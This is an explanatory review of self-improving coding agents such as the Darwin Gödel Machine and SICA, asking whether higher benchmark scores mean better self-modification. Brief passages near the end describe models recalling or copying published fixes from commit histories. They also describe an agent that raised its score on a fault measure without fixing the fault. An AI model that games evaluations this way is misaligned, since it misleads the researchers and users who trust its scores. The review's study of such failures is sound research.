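# Coding skill and self-modification skill in self-improving agents

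## How a coding agent rewrites itself

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to write software. It opens files, edits them, runs commands and reads the output until it has a solution. The agent is itself software, often a few files of Python, so a researcher can give it its own source code and ask for a better version. Several research groups have built systems that repeat this self-rewriting many times. They test every new version on a benchmark, a fixed set of programming tasks that a computer can grade, and use the high-scoring versions to produce most of the later ones. The designers expect an agent that codes better to be better at rewriting itself too.

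### The model and the scaffold

Every self-improving coding agent has two parts, a language model and the software around it, called the scaffold. The model takes in text and produces text, and its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The model cannot open a file or run a test by itself, so the scaffold does that. In their survey of the field, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) list the scaffold's parts as prompts, memory, tools and control logic, and note that other authors call it a harness. The scaffold sends the model the task and a list of tools, and the model replies with a request to run a command. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the text, which the model reads before making its next request.

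A frozen model is one whose weights stay the same for the whole experiment, so only the scaffold can improve. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) froze the model in *Darwin Gödel Machine* because training a new one takes a great deal of computing power and would have complicated the study. Any gains therefore come from getting more out of the same model, which the agent usually uses both to solve benchmark tasks and to edit itself.

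The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts from a deliberately simple agent with two tools. One runs shell commands. The other views and edits files, but it can only show a file in full or overwrite all of it. In the DGM code repository, the agent is essentially a main program, `coding_agent.py`, and a folder of tools, and the agent can edit all of this code. A separate program, `DGM_outer.py`, runs the search around the agents. The agents cannot change the search's rules for choosing the next agent and deciding which versions to keep.

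### What the benchmarks ask

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 repair tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, each task is based on an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's maintainers had already resolved. *SWE-bench Verified*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the benchmark itself, describes how the tasks work. The agent gets the project's code and a description of the issue, investigates, and changes the code. Unit tests, which are small programs that check whether a piece of code behaves as it should, then show whether the change worked. The agent does not see those tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* adds that the benchmark is called "Verified" because professional developers screened the tasks for clear descriptions and suitable tests.

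Polyglot has shorter tasks than SWE-bench, in six languages: C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. The agent mostly writes a solution from scratch in a single file, whereas a SWE-bench task may need coordinated changes in several files. The benchmark's main user is the developer of Aider, a popular hand-built coding agent. His public leaderboard lets an agent retry once after seeing the test results. Zhang and colleagues did not allow this retry, so their Polyglot scores are not comparable with the leaderboard's.

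### One iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code only after finding a mathematical proof that the rewrite is useful. Nobody can produce such proofs for most changes to a real AI system, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) uses test results instead.

The DGM stores its agents in an archive, which at the start holds only the bare agent. An iteration begins with the draw of a parent from this archive. Write $\alpha_i$ for the share of benchmark tasks that agent $i$ solved, and $n_i$ for the number of its children that can still edit code. The agent's weight in the draw is

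$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

and its chance of selection is $w_i$ divided by the sum of all the weights. (An agent with a perfect score would drop out of the draw; none got near that.) The left-hand factor rises steeply with the score. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has no children yet has a weight of 0.5, against about 0.047 for a childless agent that solves 20%, so the better agent is roughly ten times as likely to become a parent. The right-hand factor pulls the other way. Once the 50% agent has nine working children its weight is down to 0.05, about level with the untried 20% agent. No weight ever reaches zero, which means that the search can return to a mediocre version long after it has found better ones. How well the children score does not enter the formula at all: a parent of nine excellent agents and a parent of nine poor ones lose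 the same share of their weight.

A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then chooses what to change. According to the paper's appendix, o1 reads the parent's evaluation logs and writes the proposal, although the main text describes the parent as analysing its own logs. The prompt for o1 contains the parent's code, the log of a failed task, the patch the parent submitted, and the hidden tests with their results. o1 has to list possible improvements, choose one, and write it up like an issue on a software project. The instructions require a general improvement to the agent's coding ability and rule out a fix for the particular task. Zhang and colleagues picked o1 because it reasoned better than the other models they had at the time, and they see no fundamental obstacle to an agent doing the diagnosis itself. In their experiments, though, o1 proposed the changes for every parent, so only the skill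 of implementing a proposal could improve from one generation to the next.

The parent then receives the proposal as an ordinary coding task, except that the code to change is its own. It makes the edit, and the result is the child. In all experiments, the agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), an Anthropic model from October 2024, for this step. They also used it to solve the benchmark tasks in the SWE-bench run, but in the Polyglot run they solved the tasks with OpenAI's o3-mini. Agents in the Polyglot run were therefore selected as parents based on their scores with o3-mini, but edited their own code with Claude.

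Testing is the most expensive part, so the DGM tests agents on more tasks if they look promising. On SWE-bench, a child first gets 10 tasks, mainly to check whether it can edit code at all, and if it passes, it gets another 50. All 60 come from two projects, the web framework Django and the documentation tool Sphinx. Only a child that solves more than 40% of the 60 and ranks among the two best in the archive gets another 140. On Polyglot, an agent gets 10 tasks, then 50 more if it solves over 40% of the first 10.

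Finally, the DGM decides whether to keep the child. The child's code must compile and the child must still be able to edit a codebase, but it need not outperform its parent. Even so, only 51.3% of the agents generated on SWE-bench had basic editing ability, so nearly half could not have made the next self-modification.

### What the edits looked like and what they achieved

The changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent are ones a sensible tool-builder would make. One added a check on the agent's output. If the patch was empty or touched only test files, the scaffold reset the project and made the agent try again, up to three attempts in all. Another let the viewing tool show a chosen range of lines. A later edit replaced the crude overwrite command with one that swaps a given piece of text for another, but only if the old text occurs exactly once in the file. Sakana AI developed the system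 with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia. The company's plain-language summary, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, also lists a step that generates several solutions and ranks them, and a history of earlier attempts with the reasons they failed.

After 80 iterations, each of which generated one new agent, the best score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. Two of the best agent's ancestors, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents but later gave rise to agents that beat all their predecessors. On Polyglot, the best score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks used in the search. Zhang and colleagues then ran the first and best agents on the whole of Polyglot, where they scored 14.2% and 30.7%. These scores are a safer measure of the gain because the full benchmark includes many tasks that weren't used to pick the best agent.

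These results are from 2025 and used a 2024 model, so they are now mainly of interest for how much the score changed while the model stayed the same. OpenHands, the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced by April 2025, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same Claude model, so the search roughly matched what human engineers had built by hand. The search took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000. Researchers rarely repeat runs that expensive, and Zhang and colleagues report a stability check only on the much cheaper Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

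### Two other designs

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, a system much like the DGM and built at about the same time. One agent again both solves the benchmark tasks and edits its own code. SICA also keeps an archive of past versions and their results, but mainly for the agent to read. The best version so far always makes the next edit, after looking through the archive for an idea, so the search never branches off from a weaker version.

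"Best" has a particular meaning here. Robeyns and colleagues rank agents by a utility

$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{t}{300}\right)\right)$$

where $p$ is the benchmark score between 0 and 1, $c$ the cost per task in dollars and $t$ the time in seconds; a task that runs out of time earns half. Under this formula a saving of two dollars a task is worth as much as ten percentage points of benchmark score. An agent can therefore become the modifier, the one that makes the next edit, partly by being cheap and quick.

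Over 15 iterations, which cost about $7,000, SICA's score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. With so few tasks, the score fluctuated widely, from 47% at iteration 9 to 27% at iteration 13 and 53% at iteration 14. Robeyns and colleagues note that their five-minute timeout probably lowered the starting score, and that much of the early gain came from faster file editing, which matters more under a tight time limit than it normally would on SWE-bench. They also found that the first ideas in a run tended to shape later ones, so a poor start could harm the rest of the run.

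The DGM's lottery is meant to avoid that last problem. To test whether it helps, Zhang and colleagues ran a greedy variant of the DGM that, like SICA, always takes the top scorer as parent. It reached 39.7% on SWE-bench and 30.0% on Polyglot, compared with 50.0% and 38.0% for the full system. The Polyglot gap is large relative to the spread of the three repeated runs, but no such spread is available for SWE-bench.

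An older design separates the agent that writes agents from the agents that do the tasks. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) had a "meta agent" write new agents, test them, add them to an archive with their scores, and consult that archive before writing the next one. The meta agent works within a framework of under 100 lines, and for each new agent it writes a single function that takes in a task and returns an answer. It checks each idea twice for novelty before testing it, and gets up to five tries to repair code that crashes. In the experiments, GPT-4 was the meta agent and the weaker GPT-3.5 powered the agents it wrote, which were tested on tasks such as visual puzzles, school mathematics and reading comprehension.

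The best agent the meta agent designed scored 53.4% on a multilingual mathematics benchmark, compared with 39.0% for the best hand-designed agent. But none of the new agents ever wrote an agent in turn. The meta agent remained the same program throughout, and only the archive it read from grew, so a better agent could give it ideas but could not make it a better designer. Hu and colleagues noted that the meta agent is also an agent and could in principle go through the same process, but they left this for future work.

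## The assumption and the argument for it

In the DGM and SICA, unlike in ADAS, the agents that solve the benchmark tasks also write the next versions. This helps only if agents with high scores are also good at rewriting agents, and neither system measures rewriting skill when it picks a parent.

### How the designers put it

*Darwin Gödel Machine* states a "key assumption" in its introduction, that a higher benchmark score "indicates better coding capabilities, and hence better ability to self-modify and self-improve". The brief reason given in the discussion of limitations is that an agent modifies itself by editing a codebase, so a coding test should reflect its ability to do so. The paper makes the claim more firmly elsewhere. Its review of earlier work says that in the DGM, better task performance "directly reflects" a greater ability to self-improve, and its methods section treats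 the benchmark gains as a demonstration of both. That goes too far, because a benchmark gain is evidence of self-improvement ability only if one already accepts the assumption.

Robeyns and colleagues are more tentative about SICA. Gains in coding ability may help in later improvement steps, they write, "hopefully compounding".

The assumption also saves a lot of money. The DGM can score an agent on SWE-bench with 60 task attempts. Measuring how well that agent rewrites agents would require having it produce, say, ten children and scoring each of them, which takes 600 attempts for a single measurement.

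### Earlier systems with other goals

Zhang and colleagues chose coding benchmarks partly because of what they saw as a fault in two earlier systems, the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) and Gödel Agent. Both systems rewrite themselves, but to meet goals that do not necessarily require the skills needed for self-improvement.

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started from a short program that they call an improver. It takes in a piece of code and a function that scores such code, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the version with the highest score. The improver is itself a piece of code, so it can work on itself once it has a function that scores improvers. That function is the meta-utility:

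$$\hat u(I)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D}u\big(I(u,s,L)\big)$$

Here $I$ is the improver, $L$ is the language model, and $D$ is a collection of tasks, each with a starting solution $s$ and a scoring function $u$. The improver works on every task, and its meta-utility $\hat u$ is the average score of the solutions it returns. In each round, the current improver receives its own code and $\hat u$, and its output becomes the next improver.

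The main test task was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A program sees labeled strings of ten bits and has to label new ones. Each label depends on whether a hidden subset of the string's bits contains an odd number of ones, and some of the labels it sees are wrong. With GPT-4 as the language model, the average result over five runs improved during the first three rounds of self-improvement. Zelikman and colleagues then tested one of the better improvers on five other algorithmic tasks, and it beat the original improver on all five. On 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%. These tests again measured how well the program improved other programs, not how well it improved itself.

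Their reason for selecting improvers this way is an early version of the DGM's assumption. They suggest that an improver that does well on other code is more likely to be a good scaffolding program in general, and so to be good at improving itself. They offer this as an intuition, but note that results within a run may go down as well as up, partly because a better improver on the tasks "need not be better at optimizing itself". One difference between the two jobs appears in their design notes. When an improver edits itself, the prompt contains code that also contains prompts, which doesn't happen with the parity puzzle.

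Gödel Agent is a single running Python program that answers questions and rewrites itself in memory, including the part that decides how to rewrite. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, describe a step that, in simplified notation, comes to

$$(\pi',\,I')=I\big(\pi,\,I,\,g,\,U(\pi)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's way of solving problems, $I$ is its procedure for rewriting itself, $g$ is a goal stated in words, and $U(\pi)$ is the feedback score. Primes mark the new versions. The score depends only on $\pi$, so an improvement to $I$ doesn't raise it until a later rewrite produces a better $\pi$.

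The tests covered reading comprehension, school mathematics and two sets of exam questions. A constrained version running on GPT-3.5 scored 64.2% on the mathematics test, compared with 53.4% for the best ADAS agent, and led by at most 1.5 points on the other three. Changes that improve an agent's reading comprehension may not help it edit a program.

Robeyns and colleagues add that neither system is a full coding agent. Gödel Agent changes small parts of itself with special-purpose tools, and STOP works only on algorithmic problems. But the complaint about mismatched goals seems more justified for Gödel Agent than for STOP, because STOP's meta-utility scores a program on how well it improves code, which is arguably closer to self-modification than fixing a bug in Django is.

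Zhang and colleagues defined self-improvement as the coding task of changing the design of the agent's own components. Because the goal was to do well on coding benchmarks, they expected the agent to need the same skill for the benchmarks and for modifying itself.

### Three premises

Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. An agent with a higher benchmark score has more coding skill.
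2. Self-modification is a coding task, so an agent with more coding skill is better at self-modification.
3. An agent that is better at self-modification produces better descendants, which are better modifiers in their turn, so the gains compound.

A benchmark is a sample of programming tasks, and a search that tests many agents on the same sample can pick one that happens to suit those tasks. Researchers can check premise 1 by running the winning agent on held-out tasks or a different benchmark. They can also audit the original benchmark for faulty tests and tasks that were in the model's training data.

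Premise 2 classifies self-modification as a coding task and infers that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at modifying itself. The classification is hard to dispute, since a DGM parent receives a written proposal and a repository and submits a patch, as it would on SWE-bench. But the inference can fail, because coding skill is an average over many kinds of task and can rise without improvement on every kind. For example, adding instructions for running Django's test suite to the agent's prompt would help it solve more Django tasks but would not make it better at editing its own tools. A tool that replaces one exact piece of text with another, like the one the DGM's agents wrote, is useful for editing almost any file, including the agent's own. The assumption is plausible to the extent that the search finds broadly useful edits like this tool rather than narrow ones like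 the Django instructions.

Two kinds of evidence bear on this. One compares the work each skill involves. Robeyns and colleagues write that small, cheap models can solve many of their benchmark tasks, whereas improving the agent is long, complicated work that needs a powerful model. The other is an experiment in which researchers replace only the modifier.

The compounding in premise 3 requires a good edit, a child that inherits or gains skill as a modifier, and something left to improve. Robeyns and colleagues found little improvement when they ran SICA on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The o3-mini model alone already scored 87% and 79%, while the whole agent averaged 76% across the two. A better modifier might not have helped much there, because the model already did well without the scaffold.

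An archive records which agent descended from which, so researchers can compare an agent's score with the scores of its descendants. This comparison tests all three premises together, so if high scorers have mediocre descendants, the result alone does not show which premise failed.

### Stronger models and rising scores

Some of the evidence compares agents that run on different language models, and some compares agents that have the same model but different scaffolds. In STOP, for example, the improver got better over successive rounds with GPT-4, but got worse from the same starting program with GPT-3.5 and with Mixtral, an open model. A stronger model can probably write both a better parity solver and a better improver, so the two skills would rise together from model to model even if neither affected the other.

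That kind of correlation is weak evidence about the DGM or SICA, where only the scaffold changes from parent to child. Whether selection by score produces better modifiers there depends on how scaffold edits affect both skills.

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, compared seven models as the modifier, giving each the same initial scaffold, prompt templates, stream of tasks and budget. They also separated the ability to write a useful scaffold update from the ability to benefit from one while solving tasks. This distinction also applies to self-improving agents, since the same model often does both jobs. If the child scores badly, the edit may have been poor, or the model may have failed to use a good edit.

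A rising score is not enough to show that agents have become better at self-modification. The DGM's best score went from 20% to 50%, which shows that some of the edits worked, but a modifier whose skill never changed, like the meta agent in ADAS, could also produce a rising curve. Later agents would have to achieve more than earlier ones from the same starting point, and ordinary benchmarks do not test this. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a score measures whether the current agent can solve the sampled issues, not whether an update made after one issue helps the agent with a later one.

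### Defining self-modification skill and coupling

Self-modification skill is the improvement one can expect from an agent's edits, for a given starting agent and budget. Let $C(a)$ be the coding skill of agent $a$, which researchers can estimate on held-out tasks. Give a modifier $m$ a copy of a starting agent $a_0$ and a budget $b$, and let $a_m$ be the best agent it produces. Then

$$S(m;a_0,b)=\mathbb{E}\big[C(a_m)\big]-C(a_0)$$

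The expectation is an average over repeated runs, because a language model's output varies. Every modifier in a comparison gets the same $a_0$ and the same $b$. The modifier is now editing another agent's code instead of its own, but this changes little, because it would have to read its own code like any other repository.

An example from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, shows why the common start is necessary. The team includes the DGM's first author, and it now describes the DGM's assumption as "limiting". If the benchmark consisted of writing poems, an agent could become a better poet without becoming any better at modifying its own code. (Zhang and her co-authors still think that the assumption holds for coding; their doubts concern other domains.)

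Suppose an edit gives the poetry agent a rhyming dictionary, which improves its poems. If the old and new versions each modify themselves, the new version's children will probably write better poems simply because they inherit the dictionary. Judged by those poems, the new version would seem better at self-modification when it isn't. Under the definition above (with $C$ now standing for skill at poetry), both versions edit the same agent, which has no dictionary. A rhyming dictionary doesn't help with editing Python, so both correctly get the same $S$. However, the researcher has to stop the new version from copying its dictionary into the agent it is editing.

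The opposite case is an agent that edits scaffolds well but scores poorly. SICA stops a benchmark task after five minutes, whereas a self-improvement step can take about an hour. An agent that reads for ten minutes before changing anything would fail nearly every benchmark task but might still make excellent use of the hour. If it did, the definition would give it a high $S$ whatever its score. SICA lets only its best version edit, so it would probably never choose this agent. The DGM chooses parents by weighted random selection. An agent that solves 10% of the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.018, and one that solves 50% and also has no children is about 28 times as likely to become a parent.

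The choice of budget can change the ranking of modifiers. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues use improvement@k, the gain in test score of the best agent that a modifier produces within $k$ attempts. They keep the modifier fixed during those attempts so that the measure reflects its initial skill and not improvements it makes to itself. But a modifier that spends ten times as much on each attempt will look better when the budget is counted in attempts than in dollars. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), which compares the DGM with two other search methods starting from the same scaffold and model, also reports tokens, running time and cost. It treats a whole run as a single observation, which is the right unit for comparing search methods because all the agents in a run share ancestors and one lucky early edit can raise the scores of many of them.

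Coupling is the claim that changes which raise coding skill also raise self-modification skill. Take an agent $a$ and an edited version $a'$ that runs on the same model. For the edits that a search actually produces, coupling means that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[S(a')-S(a)\,\big|\,C(a')>C(a)\big]>0$$

with $a_0$ and $b$ the same for both agents. This is a claim about the average edit, so a few counterexamples do not refute it. Nor does it require that coding skill itself causes self-modification skill. The two versions differ only in the edit, and it is enough if the edits that raise one skill tend to raise the other. Selection by score needs slightly more than this to be of use: edits that raise coding skill must raise $S$ by more than other edits do. Otherwise a search that ignored the scores would breed equally good modifiers.

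### Fitness and evolvability

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) argue that the DGM and SICA both assume, explicitly or implicitly, that an agent with a higher score is more capable of improving itself. They prefer to judge an agent by its metaproductivity, meaning how good its descendants are expected to become, and they observe that score and metaproductivity do not always align. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), which describes a later system of the same type, repeats this observation.

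Metaproductivity is broader than self-modification skill because it also depends on the code an agent passes on. A mediocre modifier that passes on good tools may have better descendants than a skilled one that passes on a tangled scaffold. Metaproductivity also covers many generations of descendants. Wang and colleagues point out that a search might benefit from improving its agents' ability to self-improve first, even if their benchmark scores suffer, and working on the scores later. The slow reader in the example above could be a useful ancestor in such a search.

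Biologists similarly distinguish an organism's fitness, roughly its success in surviving and reproducing, from its evolvability, the capacity of its lineage to produce useful heritable variation. The DGM and Huxley-Gödel Machine papers both cite Richard Dawkins's essay *The Evolution of Evolvability*. Zhang and colleagues hope to imitate what they see as nature's tendency towards "an ever greater capacity to evolve", and Wang and colleagues use the biologist Julian Huxley's term "clade" for an agent and all its descendants. In these systems, the benchmark score corresponds to fitness, and self-modification skill is one component of evolvability.

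The strongest argument for coupling is that a coding agent writes its child's code, often with the same tools it uses on the benchmark, so a better tool can help with both. The analogy with biological evolution is weakest here, because an animal does not write its offspring's mutations, and there is no particular reason to expect a fitter animal to produce more useful ones.

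## Does a higher benchmark score mean better coding?

The argument for coupling starts from the premise that a higher benchmark score means more coding skill. But a score can rise for other reasons. An edit may be tailored to the tasks used in the search, such as one that adds instructions for running Django's test suite. A search that picks the top scorer from dozens of agents will tend to pick a lucky one. Faults in the benchmark can also give an agent points for something other than correct code.

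Researchers can distinguish luck from adaptation by retesting an agent. A lucky agent's score falls when it repeats the same tasks, while an agent that has adapted to those tasks keeps its score on them but does worse on new ones.

### Luck in a 60-task score

On SWE-bench, the DGM scores most working agents on 60 tasks. An agent that can solve half of all such tasks will rarely solve exactly 30 of the 60. The standard error measures how far a score typically lands from the true solve rate. For a true rate $p$ and $n$ tasks, it is

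$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{60}}\approx 0.065$$

That is 6.5 percentage points, and about one score in three misses by more. With 10 tasks the standard error is 16 points, and with 200 it is 3.5. (The formula treats the tasks as a random sample. All DGM agents get the same 60, so an easy set lifts every score together, and comparisons between agents are somewhat more reliable than these figures suggest.)

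Errors of this size matter because the search often chooses between agents that differ by only a few points. Suppose one agent's true solve rate is 40% and another's is 45%. By the same formula, the worse agent will score higher about one time in four when each is tested on 60 tasks. If the 40% agent has no children yet, scoring one standard error above its true rate raises its weight in the draw for parents from 0.27 to 0.41.

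The problem grows with the number of agents. About 40 of the 80 agents generated in the SWE-bench run could edit code. If all 40 had a true solve rate of 40% and their errors were independent, the top score among them would still average about 54%, and the top-scoring agent would seem much better than it was.

The DGM's extra 140 tasks for top scorers are a sensible precaution, since those are the agents most likely to have been lucky. But Zhang and colleagues count the first 60 tasks towards the 200-task score. An agent that truly solves 40% but scored 54% on the first 60 can expect a final score of

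$$\frac{60\times 0.54+140\times 0.40}{200}\approx 0.44$$

so it keeps about 4 of its 14 points of luck. Its score on the 140 new tasks alone would contain none.

Small samples can also cause the search to miss good agents. An agent with a true solve rate of 38%, the best score in the Polyglot run, would advance beyond the first 10 tasks in that run only about one time in three.

Even so, luck can't account for most of the DGM's rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, because 30 points is more than four standard errors. On Polyglot, the gain shrank from 24 points on the tasks used in the search to 16.5 on the full benchmark, as expected if selection had inflated the best agent's score. These figures don't show how much of the difference came from luck and how much from adaptation to the search tasks.

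Researchers can measure the noise directly by testing an unchanged system twice. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did this in a study of models that train on their own answers to mathematics problems. A model that had not yet had this training answered the same 200 problems twice, once per run, at the setting that is supposed to make its output repeatable. It appeared to have learned 6 problems and forgotten 9. Most of the noise came from the way the server handled requests in batches. In another test, 16 of the 200 answers switched between right and wrong when requests ran in parallel, but only 4 did when they ran one at a time. The study concerns changes to a model's weights, but the same control would work for scaffolds. Researchers could test the starting agent 40 times and record its best score.

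Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) found in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* that this kind of noise misleads searches for better scaffolds. All the automated methods they tested picked scaffolds that did worse than a majority vote, in which the model answers several times and the most common answer is used.

### Better scaffolds or more attempts?

A search over scaffolds also makes many attempts at the same tasks, and more attempts solve more tasks even if the scaffold never changes. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether scaffold evolution does better than spending the same budget on repeated attempts. The experiments used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and three models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. All methods started from the same scaffold, had a budget of five rounds,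 and ran twice.

In one condition, the methods received feedback on whether an attempt had passed the task's tests, and in the other, the model had to evaluate its own work. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved across the three models.

| Method | Without test results | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the starting scaffold | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Five independent attempts, best one chosen | 72.3 | 82.0 |
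| Successive attempts, each revising the last | 69.3 | 76.9 |
| One scaffold evolved across all tasks | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| Scaffold revised separately for each task | 71.8 | 75.5 |

With test results, the evolved scaffold scored 2.1 points higher than the starting scaffold in a single attempt. This gain may be noise. Both conditions include a single attempt with the starting scaffold, which doesn't use test results, yet GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4% in one and 56.9% in the other. When success in any of five attempts counted, evolution reached 79.0%, compared with 82.0% for the starting scaffold. Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the gains from evolution came largely from making multiple attempts.

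The comparison somewhat understates the benefit of evolution. The 82.0% depends on having the tests for the task being solved, which a programmer with a new bug does not have. Every future task would also need five attempts, whereas a better scaffold can be reused without extra attempts. This advantage matters only if the scaffold works on new tasks, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues report limited generalization to held-out tasks. But in the long games of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, they found that revising the scaffold for each task beat successive attempts with a fixed scaffold by 80%.

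A real improvement is more likely in the DGM than in this experiment, because the DGM began with a very crude scaffold and ran for 80 iterations instead of five rounds. Its 50% is also the score of one agent, not the share of tasks that at least one agent in the archive solved. But some of that agent's best edits, such as the retries and the ranking of several solutions, let it attempt a task more than once. Giving the starting agent the same number of attempts and the same ranking step would show how much of the 30-point gain came from those edits.

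Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check in *SEAR* on robotics agents that write control programs and save useful code for later tasks. They compared one long session with the best of three short ones that used the same total time. On the hardest simulated tasks, the best short session scored 1.6 and 2.8 points higher for the two models that usually had their first success within a short session. The long session scored 5 to 24 points higher for the three slower models. Saved code added 12 points on average where a model solved between 30% and 80% of tasks without it, but only 0.9 points where the model already solved more than 80%. So some of what these agents kept helped beyond the benefit of extra attempts, though mainly for models that had some success and room to improve.

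### Faults in the benchmarks

Even a precise score on fresh tasks can mislead if the tests are wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a February 2026 audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common fault was a test that requires a detail the task never mentions. In one task, for example, the tests fail any solution without a function named `get_annotation`.

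The 138 tasks were not a random sample, and hard tasks are the most likely to be faulty, so the rate doesn't apply to all 500 tasks. The faulty tasks the audit found make up about 16% of the benchmark.

OpenAI also found that every model it checked had seen some of the tasks in training. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix to Django's login code from a fragment of one task's description. The DGM's first 60 tasks all come from Django and Sphinx, but its agents ran on an older model that OpenAI did not check.

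These faults distort comparisons between scaffolds less than comparisons between models. A parent and child that share a frozen model also share whatever it has memorized of the benchmark, and a task that no correct solution can pass lowers both scores. Such tasks make a real improvement look smaller. A scaffold edit raises the score without improving the agent's coding only if it helps the agent exploit a fault, for instance by getting the model to recall a published fix more often.

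OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer tasks, as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after a second audit. Agents and a researcher, who made the final decisions, judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken. Human engineers judged 249 broken. From these counts, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A separate audit, in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable because they are ambiguous or their tests are too narrow.

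Yet the best pass rate on the public tasks had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have weak tests that accept an incomplete fix. A model may pass others by guessing or remembering what the tests require.

A scaffold search could make this worse, because it keeps whatever raises the score. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (the records of past changes). A scaffold that prompted its model to search the history first would score well on tasks with this flaw, and a search would favour it as a parent for new scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues report a related failure in a side experiment,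 where an agent improved its score on a measure of a fault without fixing the fault.

### Transfer to other tasks and models

Researchers usually respond to these doubts by testing the evolved agent on another benchmark. The best agent from the DGM's SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. This is strong evidence of a general gain, because that run did not use Polyglot, and Polyglot's tasks are quite different from SWE-bench's. The agent that the DGM evolved on Polyglot itself scored only slightly higher, at 30.7%.

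Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, against 20.0% for the starting agent. On 200 tasks, the standard error of such a difference is about 4 points, so the true gain could be close to zero. Plausibly, Polyglot's short, single-file exercises do little to select for scaffolds that are better at navigating large projects. The choice of benchmark therefore affects how general the resulting skill is, even among programming benchmarks.

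Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of the DGM that mainly used Polyglot's Python tasks. Its best agent did only slightly worse in the other languages than the agent evolved on all the languages.

The agent evolved on SWE-bench also beat the starting agent when both ran on other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the older Claude model, the evolved agent scored 59.5% and the starting agent scored 19.0%. With o3-mini, the scores were 33.0% and 23.0%. So the scaffold was not tuned to one model. But these tests used the same 200 SWE-bench tasks as the search, so adaptation to those tasks could still explain the higher scores.

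In the bare scaffold, the newer Claude's 19.0% was no better than its predecessor's 20.0%, so the crude tools probably held it back. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) supports this reading with a wider experiment that applied one method of scaffold evolution to eight programming languages and three models. In most combinations, the evolved scaffold solved more held-out tasks than both a minimal scaffold and a hand-built one. It helped where the model had been making recoverable mistakes in carrying out its work, and hardly at all where such mistakes were rare. A common core of edits carried over between languages and models, but other edits were specific to a language's tools and had to be evolved separately for each language.

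Other results are less favourable. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges agents by their descendants, produced an agent that scored 40.1% on unseen tasks from SWE-bench Lite, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor. SWE-bench Lite, a subset of the original benchmark, has only 300 tasks in all, so the 5.3-point gap is at best weak evidence of improvement. In *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026), two existing methods of scaffold evolution produced lower scores than the starting scaffold in 12 of 24 combinations of scaffold and benchmark, by about ten points in the worst case.

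*SEAGym* (2026) shows why a single test set is not enough. It compares methods on the tasks used to check updates, on held-out tasks of the same kind, and on tasks of a different kind. Agentic Harness Engineering, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues used for their evolved scaffold, could produce gains on all three. TF-GRPO, which draws lessons from groups of attempts at the same task, improved strongly on the tasks used to check updates, but its scores fell on tasks of a different kind. The gains from Agentic Harness Engineering need not conflict with its poor result on Terminal-Bench, where Wang, Zhu and colleagues had switched off the component that can fetch ready-made scaffolds from outside.

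In the DGM's SWE-bench run, the best agent is better at coding than the first, including on tasks that were not used to select it. A higher score is much weaker evidence of better coding when choosing between parents during the run, because the differences are often no larger than the noise in a 60-task score.

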